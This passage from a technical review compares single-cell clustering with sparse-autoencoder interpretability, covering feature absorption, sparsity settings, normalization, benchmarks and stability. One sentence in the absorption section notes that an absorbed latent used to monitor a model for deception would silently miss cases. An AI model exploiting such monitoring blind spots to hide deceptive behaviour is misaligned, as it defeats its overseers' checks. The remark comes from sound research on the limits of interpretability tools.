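The same question arises for SAEs as the dictionary grows. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents they found three, of which one responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more. They called this feature splitting.

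This split does more than divide the same category more finely. The latent for digits makes another digit less likely as the next token, because the tokenizer would have joined two adjacent digits into one token.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of "true features" and that smaller dictionaries summarize this set. If so, getting the number of latents exactly right would matter less. But they also saw latents split and merge as dictionary size changed, so a fine latent may have several coarse parents. That pattern is a warning sign in a cluster tree, but it is harder to interpret in an SAE, because one token can activate several latents at once and a fine latent may combine them.

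Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a more troublesome kind of splitting. They looked for latents that respond to words by first letter, because anyone can check the right answer. In one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" responded to most such words but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" had absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction and responded instead.

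The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Two latents, each with an activity of 1, reconstruct the sum exactly, for a total activity of 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions also reconstructs it exactly, with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower if the "starts with S" latent switches off whenever "short" appears.

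Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed version when one occurred only alongside another. In Gemma, removing the "short" latent's contribution had by far the largest effect on the model's answer about the first letter. Removing the latent had little effect once they had taken out its "starts with S" component. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity did not get rid of it.

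Some splitting is harmless. Another Gemma SAE had one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a small l, and a researcher can find and combine such latents fairly easily. With absorption, a latent fails to activate on some inputs that fit its description, and these exceptions are easy to overlook because the passages that activate it most strongly still fit. Anyone who used such a latent to monitor for deceptive behaviour would not know which cases it missed.

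*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) connects splitting and absorption. Splitting replaces a broad feature with narrower ones that never occur together. Absorption does nearly the same, except that one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". In both cases, the SAE turns a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, which clustering programs produce by design. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes building the hierarchy into the SAE instead.

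### Taking latents apart

A larger dictionary can split the latents of a smaller one, much as a higher resolution splits clusters, but it can also add information that the smaller one lacked. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by stitching, which means adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. A drop in reconstruction error means that the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise means that the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. In practice, the team sorted latents by their cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE, with a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, including a latent for the phrase "make sure".

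The team then asked whether the latents of a large SAE are indivisible. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs six latents, two of them active for a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active, so the sparsity penalty is lower. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of the 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

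These parts are informative but account for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may well contain something specific to Einstein that "famous German scientist" leaves out. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose and advise researchers to try several and keep the one that suits the task. This is similar to Bioconductor's advice about resolution and has the same weakness, because a researcher may keep the size with the most appealing latents.

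### How many latents should be active

The other setting, besides dictionary size, is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Researchers have usually treated the choice of L0 as a trade-off in which fewer active latents make a description simpler but less accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting L0 incorrectly produces incorrect latents.

SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18 were trained on a toy model with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. At 11 the SAE recovered the features exactly. At 18 some latents were mixtures, though many were still right. At 5 every latent mixed its own feature with parts of others that tended to occur with it. Features that seldom occur together also get mixed, but with a negative sign, so a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

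Reconstruction error does not reveal the problem. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Training therefore moves the SAE away from the true features, and a researcher who chose between the two by error would reject the correct dictionary. Starting with too many active latents and reducing them to 11 during training still recovered the features, but starting with too few and increasing them did not fully work.

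Nobody knows the true L0 in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, so the average absolute cosine between pairs of latents should be lowest near the right L0. This held in the toy model. In Gemma-2-2b, the average was flat over a long range but rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and the latents were best at recognising labelled concepts roughly near that point. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the measure is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one.

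Chanin and colleagues found a different range in the first-letter tests on the same model. The cleanest latents appeared at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though they cautioned against reading these values as optimal. There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become purer while others had become more mixed, so one setting can be too high for some features and too low for others. Similarly, one clustering resolution can be too high for some groups and too low for others when the groups differ in size.

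### Dictionary size compared with resolution

An SAE that allows only one active latent per token works almost exactly like a clustering method. It sorts tokens into exclusive groups, each around a direction, much as k-means sorts cells around centres. Its dictionary size is more like k, which the analyst sets directly, than like γ, and adding latents mostly makes the groups smaller.

The parallel is weaker when several latents can be active at once, because a token can then activate both a broad latent and a narrow one. A larger dictionary can also capture information that a smaller one missed entirely, as in the "make sure" example, whereas even the coarsest clustering assigns every cell to a cluster.

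Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that large SAEs keep broad latents alongside narrow ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs matched a direction in every larger SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones and many more narrow ones. When they ran k-means with more clusters, the clusters only became smaller.

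They also found that some broad latents got worse at medium SAE sizes and then recovered at larger ones. This happened to a latent for texts beginning with "a". At medium sizes, latents for "ab" and "ap" covered some of those texts instead. The smaller SAEs had used 32 active latents and the largest had used 128. When they gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. Feature splitting may therefore come largely from allowing too few active latents.

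Some of the composed latents that Leask and colleagues found might split into separate latents if more could be active at once. Their GPT-2 SAEs had only about 35 to 44 latents active on average, across dictionaries from 768 to 49,152 latents. Leask and colleagues describe a latent for Einstein, from a large dictionary, as a sum of broader latents. By contrast, Peng and colleagues describe a latent from a small dictionary, which responds to "transform" in several senses, as a sum of narrower ones, including one for the Transformers franchise and one for electrical transformers. Either sum can be a good approximation, so writing one latent in terms of others does not establish which of them the network uses.

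## Normalization, gene selection and the choice of algorithm

Resolution and dictionary size are obvious controls on how many categories an analysis returns. Earlier steps can also create or remove a category, but analysts are less likely to suspect them. For example, normalization is meant to make cells comparable but can make identical cells look different.

### How a logarithm turns depth into a difference

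Suppose one gene makes up 1 in 10,000 of the RNA molecules in two identical cells. The laboratory counts 1,000 molecules from the first cell and 10,000 from the second, so the gene's expected count is 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second. The analyst then scales each cell's counts to a total of 10,000, which multiplies the first cell's counts by ten and leaves the second cell's unchanged. The gene now averages 1 in both, as it should for identical cells.

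The trouble starts with the logarithm. Real counts are whole numbers that vary by chance, roughly according to the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. In the shallow cell the gene's count is 0 about 90% of the time and 1 about 9% of the time, so its scaled value is nearly always 0 or 10. In the deep cell, values of 0, 1 and 2 are all common. The average of the natural logarithm log(1 + x) over many such cells is

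shallow: 0.905 log 1 + 0.090 log 11 + 0.005 log 21 + … ≈ 0.23

deep: 0.368 log 1 + 0.368 log 2 + 0.184 log 3 + … ≈ 0.57

A logarithm compresses large values more than small ones, so after the transformation one 10 adds less to the average than ten 1s. A gap of 0.34 in one gene would have little effect alone, but other rare genes shift in the same direction, which makes shallowly sequenced cells resemble each other.

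In *Overcoming systematic errors caused by log-transformation of normalized single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Lun (2018) showed that this effect can produce artificial populations in simulated cells, and found similar errors in real data. He recommends a larger pseudo-count, the number added before taking the logarithm, and derives how large it must be to keep the error below a chosen threshold. In the example, adding 10 instead of 1 reduces the gap from 0.34 to about 0.02. But it also shrinks real differences, such as the log difference between values of 1 and 2, which falls from 0.41 to 0.09.

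Townes, Hicks and colleagues (2019), in *Feature selection and dimension reduction for single-cell RNA-Seq*, looked for the effect in data with no biological variation, from 1,015 droplets that each contained the same mixture of 92 synthetic RNAs. After the usual scaling and log transformation, the first principal component had a correlation of 0.8 with the share of zeros in each droplet, which depends mainly on sequencing depth. In 2,612 monocytes, one type of blood cell, the correlation was 0.98. Without the log transformation, the correlations were 0.1 for the droplets and 0.7 for the monocytes. A clustering program that uses such a component may well divide the cells by sequencing depth.

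The error matters most for genes with low activity. *Normalization of single-cell RNA-seq counts by log(x+1) or log(1+x)* notes that these include many genes of interest in coronavirus infection, and suggests comparing the fraction of cells in which a gene appears. But this fraction also depends on depth. The gene in the example would appear in about 10% of shallow cells and 63% of deep ones, so the comparison is reliable only between groups of similar depth.

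### Alternatives to the logarithm

One remedy is to replace each count with a Pearson residual, which measures how far the count lies from what the cell's depth would predict:

r = (y − μ) / √(μ + αμ²)

Here y is the count, μ is the count expected if the gene were equally active in every cell, and α is the overdispersion, the variation beyond what the Poisson distribution predicts. The expected count is 0.1 in the shallow cell and 1 in the deep cell. With α = 0, a count of 1 becomes 2.8 in the shallow cell and 0 in the deep cell, and a count of 0 becomes −0.3 and −1, respectively. The average is zero in both cells, so the artificial difference disappears. However, the formula only shifts and stretches each gene's counts within cells of a given depth, so a gene that is very active in one population keeps a very large spread there, which can affect clustering.

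A second remedy is to model the raw counts directly. Townes and colleagues developed a version of principal components analysis that assumes Poisson counts. It removed the correlation with depth in both control datasets, and on two mixtures of purified blood cells it produced clusters closer to the known types. It took 4.7 minutes on 3,994 cells, compared with 7 seconds for the ordinary method.

A third is to choose a variance-stabilizing transformation, a function that makes counts vary by about the same amount whether a gene is rare or common. If the variance is μ + αμ², the function is

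g(y) = acosh(2αy + 1) / √α

The logarithm approximates this function when the pseudo-count is 1/(4α), so choosing a pseudo-count means making an assumption about noise. In *Comparison of transformations for single-cell RNA-seq data*, Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber (2023) calculate the overdispersion that common choices imply for cells with about 5,000 counts. Scaling to a million and adding 1 is equivalent to adding 0.005 to the raw count, which implies an overdispersion of 50, about a hundred times that of typical data. Scaling to 10,000 and adding 1, as the Seurat package does, is equivalent to adding 0.5 and implies an overdispersion of 0.5, which is closer to real data.

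Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber compared 22 transformations by whether they gave each cell the right nearest neighbours, since clustering programs build their graphs from these. In ten real datasets, they split the genes randomly into two halves and checked whether both halves gave the same neighbours. In simulated data, they compared each transformation's neighbours with the true ones. In five datasets with more than 50,000 counts per cell, they first found the neighbours that all the transformations agreed on, then discarded counts until about 5,000 per cell remained and checked which transformations still found those neighbours.

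The plain logarithm, with a pseudo-count of 1 and followed by principal components analysis, did as well as or better than the more elaborate methods. Pearson residuals did about equally well. Methods that infer each gene's underlying activity did worse and used over 90% of the 24 years of processor time. But in droplets of identical RNA, the logarithm left differences in sequencing depth clearly visible, and other transformations removed them better. Depth also affects both halves of the genes in the same way, so a transformation that fails to remove its effect could score too well in the first test. This problem affects the other two tests less, and on three datasets the logarithm did no worse than the other methods even for cells of extreme depth.

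These results seem to contradict Townes and colleagues, who call the logarithm detrimental. This is partly because Townes and colleagues scaled each cell's counts to a total of one million before taking the logarithm, a version that Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber also found performs poorly. Much of the dispute may therefore concern the pseudo-count more than the logarithm.

### How much the choice of genes matters

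Researchers can measure a gene's variability in several ways, and the choice affects which genes they select. Schneider and colleagues (*Use of “default” parameter settings when analyzing single cell RNA sequencing data*, 2020) applied Seurat's three selection methods to one ovarian tumour. Together the methods chose 1,750 genes, but only 439 appeared on all three lists, and half appeared on just one. However, only 2% of cells were assigned a different cell type. Cells changed cluster more often than type, because several clusters can share a type.

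The number of genes also mattered, mainly when it was too small. Cutting the list from 1,125 genes to 168 changed the clusters a good deal, while extending it to 3,358 changed them little. Dollinger, Silkwood and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically principled feature selection for single cell transcriptomics*, report that even randomly chosen genes can be good enough to identify routine cell types, but that the number of genes and how they are chosen matter strongly for detecting subtle differences. A method that separates neurons from immune cells well may therefore be poor at separating subtypes of one kind of neuron.

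### One tumour analysed 5,120 times

Schneider and colleagues also varied the later settings, running Seurat on the tumour's 4,344 cells with every combination of eight numbers of principal components, eight numbers of neighbours, eight rules for pruning the graph and ten resolutions. The 5,120 runs produced between 6 and 27 clusters. The most common result was 14 clusters, which the team used as a baseline for testing the effect of normalization.

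| Normalization | Clusters | Agreement with the baseline (ARI) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm, scaled to 10,000 (baseline) | 14 | 1 |
| Relative counts, no logarithm | 11 | 0.6 range |
| Centred log ratio | 10 | 0.6 range |
| Logarithm, scaled to 1,000 | 15 | 0.8 range |
| Logarithm, scaled to 100,000 | 13 | 0.8 range |

Scaling to 1,000 instead of 10,000 is equivalent to using a pseudo-count ten times as large. This change created a new cluster from a few cells that the baseline analysis had labelled macrophages, and relabelled them as B cells. Scaling to 100,000 removed a different cluster and relabelled its cells as endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The baseline divided the fibroblasts into three clusters. The other two normalization methods each divided them into two, but the clusters differed between the methods.

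Most cells kept their broad type throughout, so the tumour's main composition was fairly secure. The small clusters, where researchers often hope to find something new, were less secure. Schneider and colleagues recommend running the analysis with many settings and choosing the number of clusters that appears most often. This is better than relying on one run, but the result depends on which settings the analyst includes, and a grid with more high resolutions would favour a larger number.

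### Comparisons of clustering programs

Duò and colleagues tested 12 clustering methods on nine real datasets and three simulated ones in *A systematic performance evaluation of clustering methods for single-cell RNA-seq data* (2018). The labels for the real cells came from sources other than their RNA counts, such as cell sorting or the time of collection. They gave each method the same filtered cells and genes, and varied the number of clusters and the rule for choosing genes.

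Nearly all the methods recovered groups that were far apart, at least with two of the three rules for choosing genes. SC3 and Seurat often scored highest, though no method was best on every dataset and number of clusters. Only these two separated the mixtures of blood cells well. Combining two methods usually did no better than the better of the two alone. On one set of developing muscle cells, every method scored an ARI below 0.5. The labels there were the cells' collection times, and Duò and colleagues think that other, stronger signals dominated the clustering. A low score can therefore mean that an algorithm found a real grouping other than the labelled one.

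Default settings can fail even on easy datasets. On 925 cells from three lung-cancer cell lines, which researchers can tell apart by their DNA, six of twelve programs returned between 2 and 85 extra clusters. Most of these extra clusters contained cells from only one line, so the programs had mostly split real groups rather than mixed them. On fresh blood cells, most programs' clusters were more strongly associated with sequencing depth than the inferred cell types were. TSCAN's clusters accounted for more than half of the variation in depth. Real cell types do differ in how much RNA they contain, but the inferred types explained much less of that variation.

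In *Benchmark and Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Clustering Methods*, Krzak, Raykov and colleagues (2019) also varied the settings within each program. They ran 13 methods on 17 real datasets and on simulated ones in which they controlled the number of cells, the size and separation of the groups, and the share of missing counts. For the raw-count datasets, they compared unprocessed, filtered, and filtered and normalized versions. They attribute much of the variation in performance to the settings the user chooses, so a ranking of programs at their default settings partly reflects how those defaults were chosen.

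*On the benchmarking of clustering algorithms and hyperparameter influence* (2025) argues that methodological flaws undermine many comparisons of clustering algorithms. Some use datasets that do not represent the range of experiments, or prepare the data differently for different algorithms. Others explore few settings, or take their "true" labels from an earlier clustering, which could favour algorithms like the one that produced them. To illustrate a better procedure, the study compares Leiden and Louvain on 22 datasets, in 34,911,660 combinations of dataset and settings, and finds no significant difference in performance. How the graph was built and which score the algorithm maximized had a critical influence, although most users pay more attention to which algorithm they use.

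### Packages and versions

The two main packages, Seurat and Scanpy, differ in these less visible choices. In the comparison by Rich and colleagues, the packages filtered the blood cells identically, and their log transformations gave identical results on the same table. They first diverged at gene selection, where only 22% of the genes selected by either package appeared in both lists. In the graphs they then built, the median overlap between a cell's neighbours in one and its neighbours in the other was 11%. Seurat then reported about 50% more significant marker genes than Scanpy.

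Most of these differences came from the packages' default settings. When the team matched the settings, the two packages selected the same genes and computed the same principal components. Given the same graph and settings, they also returned identical Leiden clusters, but their Louvain clusters still differed. *A comparison of marker gene selection methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* points out a difference in defaults that neither package documented. Scanpy normally selects only genes that are more active in a cluster, while Seurat can also select genes that are less active.

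Rich and colleagues compared the effect of switching packages with the effect of discarding data within one package. Switching packages changed the results about as much as keeping less than 5% of the sequencing reads or less than 20% of the cells. These percentages are so low partly because the analysis of these blood cells tolerates missing data well.

Upgrading the software can have a similar effect. Rich and colleagues compared version 5 of Seurat with version 4, and version 1.9 of Scanpy with version 1.4, and found differences in the marker genes. According to the abstract for a Bioconductor conference talk on the work, the version of Cell Ranger, the program that produces the count table, can affect every later step, especially when versions differ in whether they count introns, the stretches of RNA that a cell normally cuts out.

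### The shape of a group

No ranking of algorithms can hold for all data, because each algorithm favours groups of a certain shape. K-means, for example, minimizes the average squared distance from cells to the centres of their groups, which favours compact, round groups. Suppose the cells form two parallel strips, 10 units long and 1 unit apart. Grouping the cells by strip gives an average squared distance of 10²/12, or about 8.3. Cutting both strips in half and joining the halves at each end gives 5²/12 + 0.5², or about 2.3, so k-means favours this grouping even though it is wrong.

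Single linkage, which repeatedly joins the two groups with the closest pair of cells, recovers the strips as long as neighbours within a strip are less than 1 unit apart. But a few cells between the strips can form a bridge that causes single linkage to merge them, though the same cells would hardly affect k-means. An analyst who doesn't know the shape of the groups can't tell from the output which of these mistakes has happened.

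In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved a more general limit. No method that uses the distances between points to divide a finite set of at least two points into groups can satisfy three conditions at once. Scale invariance requires that multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged. Richness requires that every possible division results from some set of distances. Consistency requires that the groups stay the same if no distance within a group grows and no distance between groups shrinks.

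With two points there is only one distance, so scale invariance makes the clustering the same whatever that distance is. Richness, however, requires the points to be grouped together at some distances and separated at others. With more points, the proof also needs consistency.

Kleinberg also showed that a method can satisfy any two of the conditions. An analyst who fixes the number of groups gives up richness, and one who sets an absolute distance cutoff gives up scale invariance. It is doubtful that a method should satisfy consistency. If the cells of one group drew together into two tight clumps, a biologist would probably want to see two groups, but a consistent method would have to keep them as one. An analyst has to give up at least one condition, and the data alone cannot determine which. The theorem doesn't rank algorithms or rule out real cell types.

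### The geometry that each SAE can find

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about SAEs in *Projecting Assumptions*. A latent represents exactly one concept only if it is active on all the activations that carry the concept and on no others. The SAE's design limits the shape of the region in which a latent can be active, and so limits which concepts it can isolate.

A ReLU latent is active wherever its score is above zero, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the activations for three concepts lie along a line, near −3, 1 and 3. Any boundary that puts 1 on the active side also puts −3 or 3 there, so no ReLU latent can respond to the middle concept alone. JumpReLU moves the threshold but keeps the flat boundary. In a TopK SAE, only the highest-scoring latents are active, which gives them more flexible, wedge-shaped regions. But a TopK SAE uses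 the same number of latents for every token, even though some concepts need more dimensions than others.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, which measures the distance from an activation to each of a set of learned reference points. A latent is active when the activation is near its reference point, and the number of active latents can vary.

| SAE design | Where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
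|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary can separate from all others |
| TopK | A set of wedges around the origin | Those that differ in angle and have equal dimension |
| SpaDE | Near a reference point | Those that lie far enough apart |

They first tested these predictions on artificial two-dimensional clusters, using the F1 score, which is 1 when a latent responds to every example of a concept and to nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 on one that it could not. SpaDE reached 1 on both, although it sometimes split a cluster further. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while the other designs adjusted the number of active latents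 to each cluster.

The team then tested the designs on real networks. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, some of SpaDE's latents matched parts of speech perfectly. In DINOv2, an image model, its best latents matched image classes more closely than those of the other designs, with perfect scores for a few classes such as French horns and gas pumps.

The tests of ReLU and TopK support the general argument, but the comparison with SpaDE is less neutral. Hindupur and colleagues built SpaDE to handle the two properties they tested. They also used concepts that exclude each other, as they acknowledge, so each item belonged to one class. These conditions favor a method that resembles clustering around reference points. SpaDE's advantage could shrink in the usual case for SAEs, where one token carries many concepts at once. They argue that no single design will suit every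 kind of concept, and do not present SpaDE as the best SAE.

Bhalla and colleagues draw a related distinction between methods that treat concepts as directions and methods that treat them as points. If a network represents the weekdays as a circle, for example, points can serve as landmarks along it. A researcher who switched from one kind of method to the other would get a different list of features from the same network.

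Reconstruction error is unlikely to reveal which list is incomplete. Hindupur and colleagues note that different SAE designs generally achieve similar accuracy and sparsity, even though they may find different concepts.

### Five explanations of the same prediction

Other interpretability methods, including some that biologists use, also give conflicting results. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, examined neural networks that read a DNA sequence and predict whether a particular transcription factor will bind to it. They applied five attribution methods, which score how much each position in the sequence contributed to the prediction. The comparison covered three networks and five transcription factors.

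The average rank correlation between the scores of any two methods was below 0.4, and for one pair it was slightly negative. Even when each method's 20 most important positions were compared, on average less than half of the positions picked by either method were picked by both. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the methods measure different things. One measures how positions depend on each other, and Zhou and colleagues had to average its results to get a score for each position. But a biologist who wants to know which part of the sequence matters still gets five different answers.

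The methods worked better for some proteins than for others. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding site, all five found the site reasonably well. For SP1 and TBP, whose sites lie in DNA rich in particular letters, nearly all the explanations highlighted other parts of the sequence, although it was easy to find examples that looked convincing. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to survey 3,575 genomics papers that applied interpretable machine learning. In 86% of them, the researchers had used only one method, so they could not have noticed a disagreement between methods.

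## Stability when the analysis is run again

The same method can give different results from one run to the next, and a researcher who runs it only once won't notice. K-means, Louvain and SAE training all start from random numbers, and the cells in an experiment are only a sample of the tissue. Stability is the degree to which the same categories reappear when someone repeats the analysis with small changes.

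### What changes between runs

The computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, defines the instability of a clustering method as the expected distance between two of its results:

Instab(k, n) = E[d(C, C′)]

C and C′ are the groupings into k clusters that the method returns for two separate samples of n cells from the same population. E is the average over all such pairs of samples, and d is a distance between groupings, commonly the share of cells whose labels differ after renumbering the clusters in one grouping to best match the other. In the first section, six cells were grouped into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, and then into {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Only c changes clusters, so the distance is 1/6.

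A laboratory with one tissue sample can't draw new samples at will, so analysts imitate them by leaving out some of the cells or adding noise to the counts. Too large a change can destroy the structure they are looking for, but after too small a change the same clusters return simply because the data are almost the same. Von Luxburg notes that this trade-off is hard to quantify in practice.

Stability also depends on what the analyst varies. Changing only the random seed tests whether the algorithm reaches the same answer from different starting points. Changing the sample of cells tests whether the answer depends on which cells the laboratory collected. Changing the settings or the method is a stricter test, but a failure is harder to interpret, since a higher resolution is supposed to return more groups. A method can pass one test and fail another. For example, ordinary hierarchical clustering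 uses no random numbers, so changing the seed never changes its clusters, but removing a few cells may.

Von Luxburg distinguishes two ways clustering results can differ. In jittering, the boundary between two clusters shifts slightly from sample to sample, and a few cells near it switch clusters. In jumping, the algorithm reaches an entirely different grouping, usually because it started from a different point. Adding cells reduces jittering but doesn't necessarily prevent jumping.

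### Subsampling cells to choose a resolution

Patterson-Cross, Levine and Menon (2021), in *Selecting single cell clustering parameter values using subsampling-based robustness metrics*, turn this idea into a procedure called chooseR. For each resolution, chooseR clusters all the cells once to get reference clusters. It then clusters 100 random subsets, each with 80% of the cells, and records how often each pair of cells falls in the same cluster. Any two cells are both included in about 64 of the 100 runs. If they share a cluster in 48 of those, their co-clustering frequency is 48/64, or 0.75, and chooseR sets the distance between them to 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

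From these distances the program computes a silhouette score for every cell:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the cell's average distance to the other cells in its reference cluster, and b is its average distance to the cells in the nearest other cluster. A cell that clusters with members of its own cluster 90% of the time and with members of the neighbouring cluster 30% of the time has a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, which gives a score of 0.86. With frequencies of 60% and 50%, the score falls to 0.2. A cluster's robustness score is the average of its cells' scores.

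To compare resolutions, chooseR then uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement. At each resolution, it resamples the list of cluster scores 25,000 times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the median. The threshold is the highest lower bound among these intervals. Among the resolutions whose median is above the threshold, chooseR picks the one with the most clusters. Suppose 8 clusters have a median of 0.90 with an interval from 0.80 to 0.95, 20 clusters have a median of 0.85 with an interval from 0.78 to 0.90, and 40 clusters have a median of 0.60 with an interval from 0.50 to 0.70. The threshold is 0.80, so chooseR picks 20 clusters.

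An analyst could also bootstrap the cells, but a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the original cells, and the rest of the sample is duplicates. In a neighbour graph, duplicates are always each other's nearest neighbours, which creates tight groups that don't reflect biology. Subsampling without replacement avoids this.

On about 11,000 blood cells, chooseR selected a resolution of 2 for Seurat, which gave 29 clusters. For scVI, a program based on a neural network, it selected 1.6, which gave 30. These two sets of clusters agreed better with each other than either did with the other program's clusters at less suitable resolutions. On neurons from the mouse spinal cord, the clusters broadly matched the 43 types in the published annotation. The least robust clusters were among the ventral neurons, whose types biologists already knew to be closely related.

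chooseR's robustness scores for individual clusters may well be more useful than the resolution it selects. In a smaller set of blood cells, it selected a resolution that merged two annotated kinds of monocyte and mixed cytotoxic T cells with natural killer cells. These clusters had low robustness scores, so an analyst would have known to re-examine them.

Patterson-Cross and colleagues acknowledge that selecting for many robust clusters may bias the result towards slight over-clustering. The chosen resolution also depends on subset size. On the 11,000 blood cells, 50% subsets gave the same resolution as 80% subsets, but 20% subsets gave a resolution of 4 instead of 2, with much lower scores. Heavy subsampling affects small populations most. A cluster of 36 cells keeps about 29 in an 80% subset and about 7 in a 20% subset.

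The runs may also share more than they should, which is easier to overlook. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon*, a study of the fish forebrain, altered chooseR so that every subset went through normalization and principal components analysis again. Otherwise each run would reuse genes and axes chosen partly from the cells it was supposed to leave out. Even with this correction, all the subsets come from the same tissue and the same laboratory procedure. If a program has split the cells by sequencing depth, every subset will contain both shallowly and deeply sequenced cells, so the split will return each time, and only new samples can expose the error.

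### Combining several clusterings

An analyst can combine unstable results instead of choosing among them. The clustering program SC3 does this within a single method, as *CHAI* (Lodi, Lodi and colleagues, 2024) describes. SC3 measures the distances between cells in three ways, transforms them and runs k-means on each version. It turns each result into a table with a 1 for every pair of cells that share a cluster and a 0 for every other pair. It then averages the tables and applies hierarchical clustering to the average.

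Lodi and colleagues apply the same averaging to the results of seven different methods:

M̄_ij = (1/n) Σ_k M_ij^(k)

The average similarity of two cells is the fraction of methods that put them together. Suppose that six of the seven methods merge a rare population with the T cells, while the seventh separates it. The average similarity between the rare cells and the T cells is then 6/7, or 0.86, compared with 1 within each group. These averages still reflect the seventh method's split, but a final clustering will make many other divisions first. The rare population will therefore usually be missing from the result, whether or not the seventh method was right.

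The votes are not independent either. Two of the seven methods are versions of Seurat, and a third, CHOIR, also uses Louvain or Leiden clustering. Methods that share an algorithm or a normalization can share its errors, and averaging makes them look like agreement. Lodi and colleagues report that their combinations outperformed single methods on several benchmark datasets. Duò and colleagues found little gain from combining methods in *A systematic performance evaluation of clustering methods for single-cell RNA-seq data*. They note that several of the best single methods already build some consensus internally, which may explain the result.

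*Improving replicability in single-cell RNA-Seq cell type discovery with Dune* (Roux de Bézieux, Street and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that keeps the clusterings separate and merges clusters within each one until they agree. Dune scores agreement by normalized mutual information, which measures how much knowing a cell's cluster in one clustering reveals about its cluster in another. At each step, it tries every possible merger of two clusters within the same clustering and makes the one that raises the average agreement most. It stops when no merger raises the average. In one demonstration, 900 simulated points formed nine groups on a grid. K-means and hierarchical clustering each divided the points into 20 clusters, and Dune merged both results into nearly the same nine.

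Dune works if all the methods capture some common, coarser structure, which Roux de Bézieux and colleagues state as their main assumption. It can merge clusters but cannot split them. If six groupings combine two populations and a seventh keeps them apart, merging them in the seventh makes all the groupings agree, so Dune will erase the distinction.

A third program, scTriangulate, is meant to protect such distinctions. Li, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Decision level integration of unimodal and multimodal single cell data with scTriangulate*, argue for giving each cell its most stable label rather than its most common one. Each clustering assigns the cell a label, and the program gives each cluster four scores. One score is the share of the cluster's cells that lie closer to its centre than to any other cluster's. Two measure how exclusive the cluster's fifth and tenth best markers are,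 and the last is the accuracy of a classifier trained to recognise the cluster. The program combines the scores with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each player with its average contribution to every possible team. The cell gets the label with the highest value, even if only one clustering assigned it.

The program then removes any winning cluster that has kept fewer than 10 cells, or less than 25% of its original cells, and gives those cells the label of their nearest neighbours. It found a rare kind of natural killer cell in blood samples from two donors, but removed the population in one of them because too few of its cells had kept the label, even though the cluster had won the vote.

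Li and colleagues use "stability" differently from von Luxburg. The four scores measure how distinct a cluster looks in the data, without running the clustering again. They often use the same gene counts that produced the cluster, and a cluster that arose by chance can also look distinct. Chance clusters are therefore a more serious risk for scTriangulate than for methods that require agreement.

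### A wrong answer can be perfectly stable

The main theoretical objection to choosing clusters by stability is in Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál's *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006). They consider algorithms that try to minimise some quantity, such as the average squared distance to a centre in k-means. They prove that if one grouping is clearly the best for the whole population by that measure, the algorithm will return nearly the same grouping from every sufficiently large sample. The grouping is then stable even if it has the wrong number of clusters.

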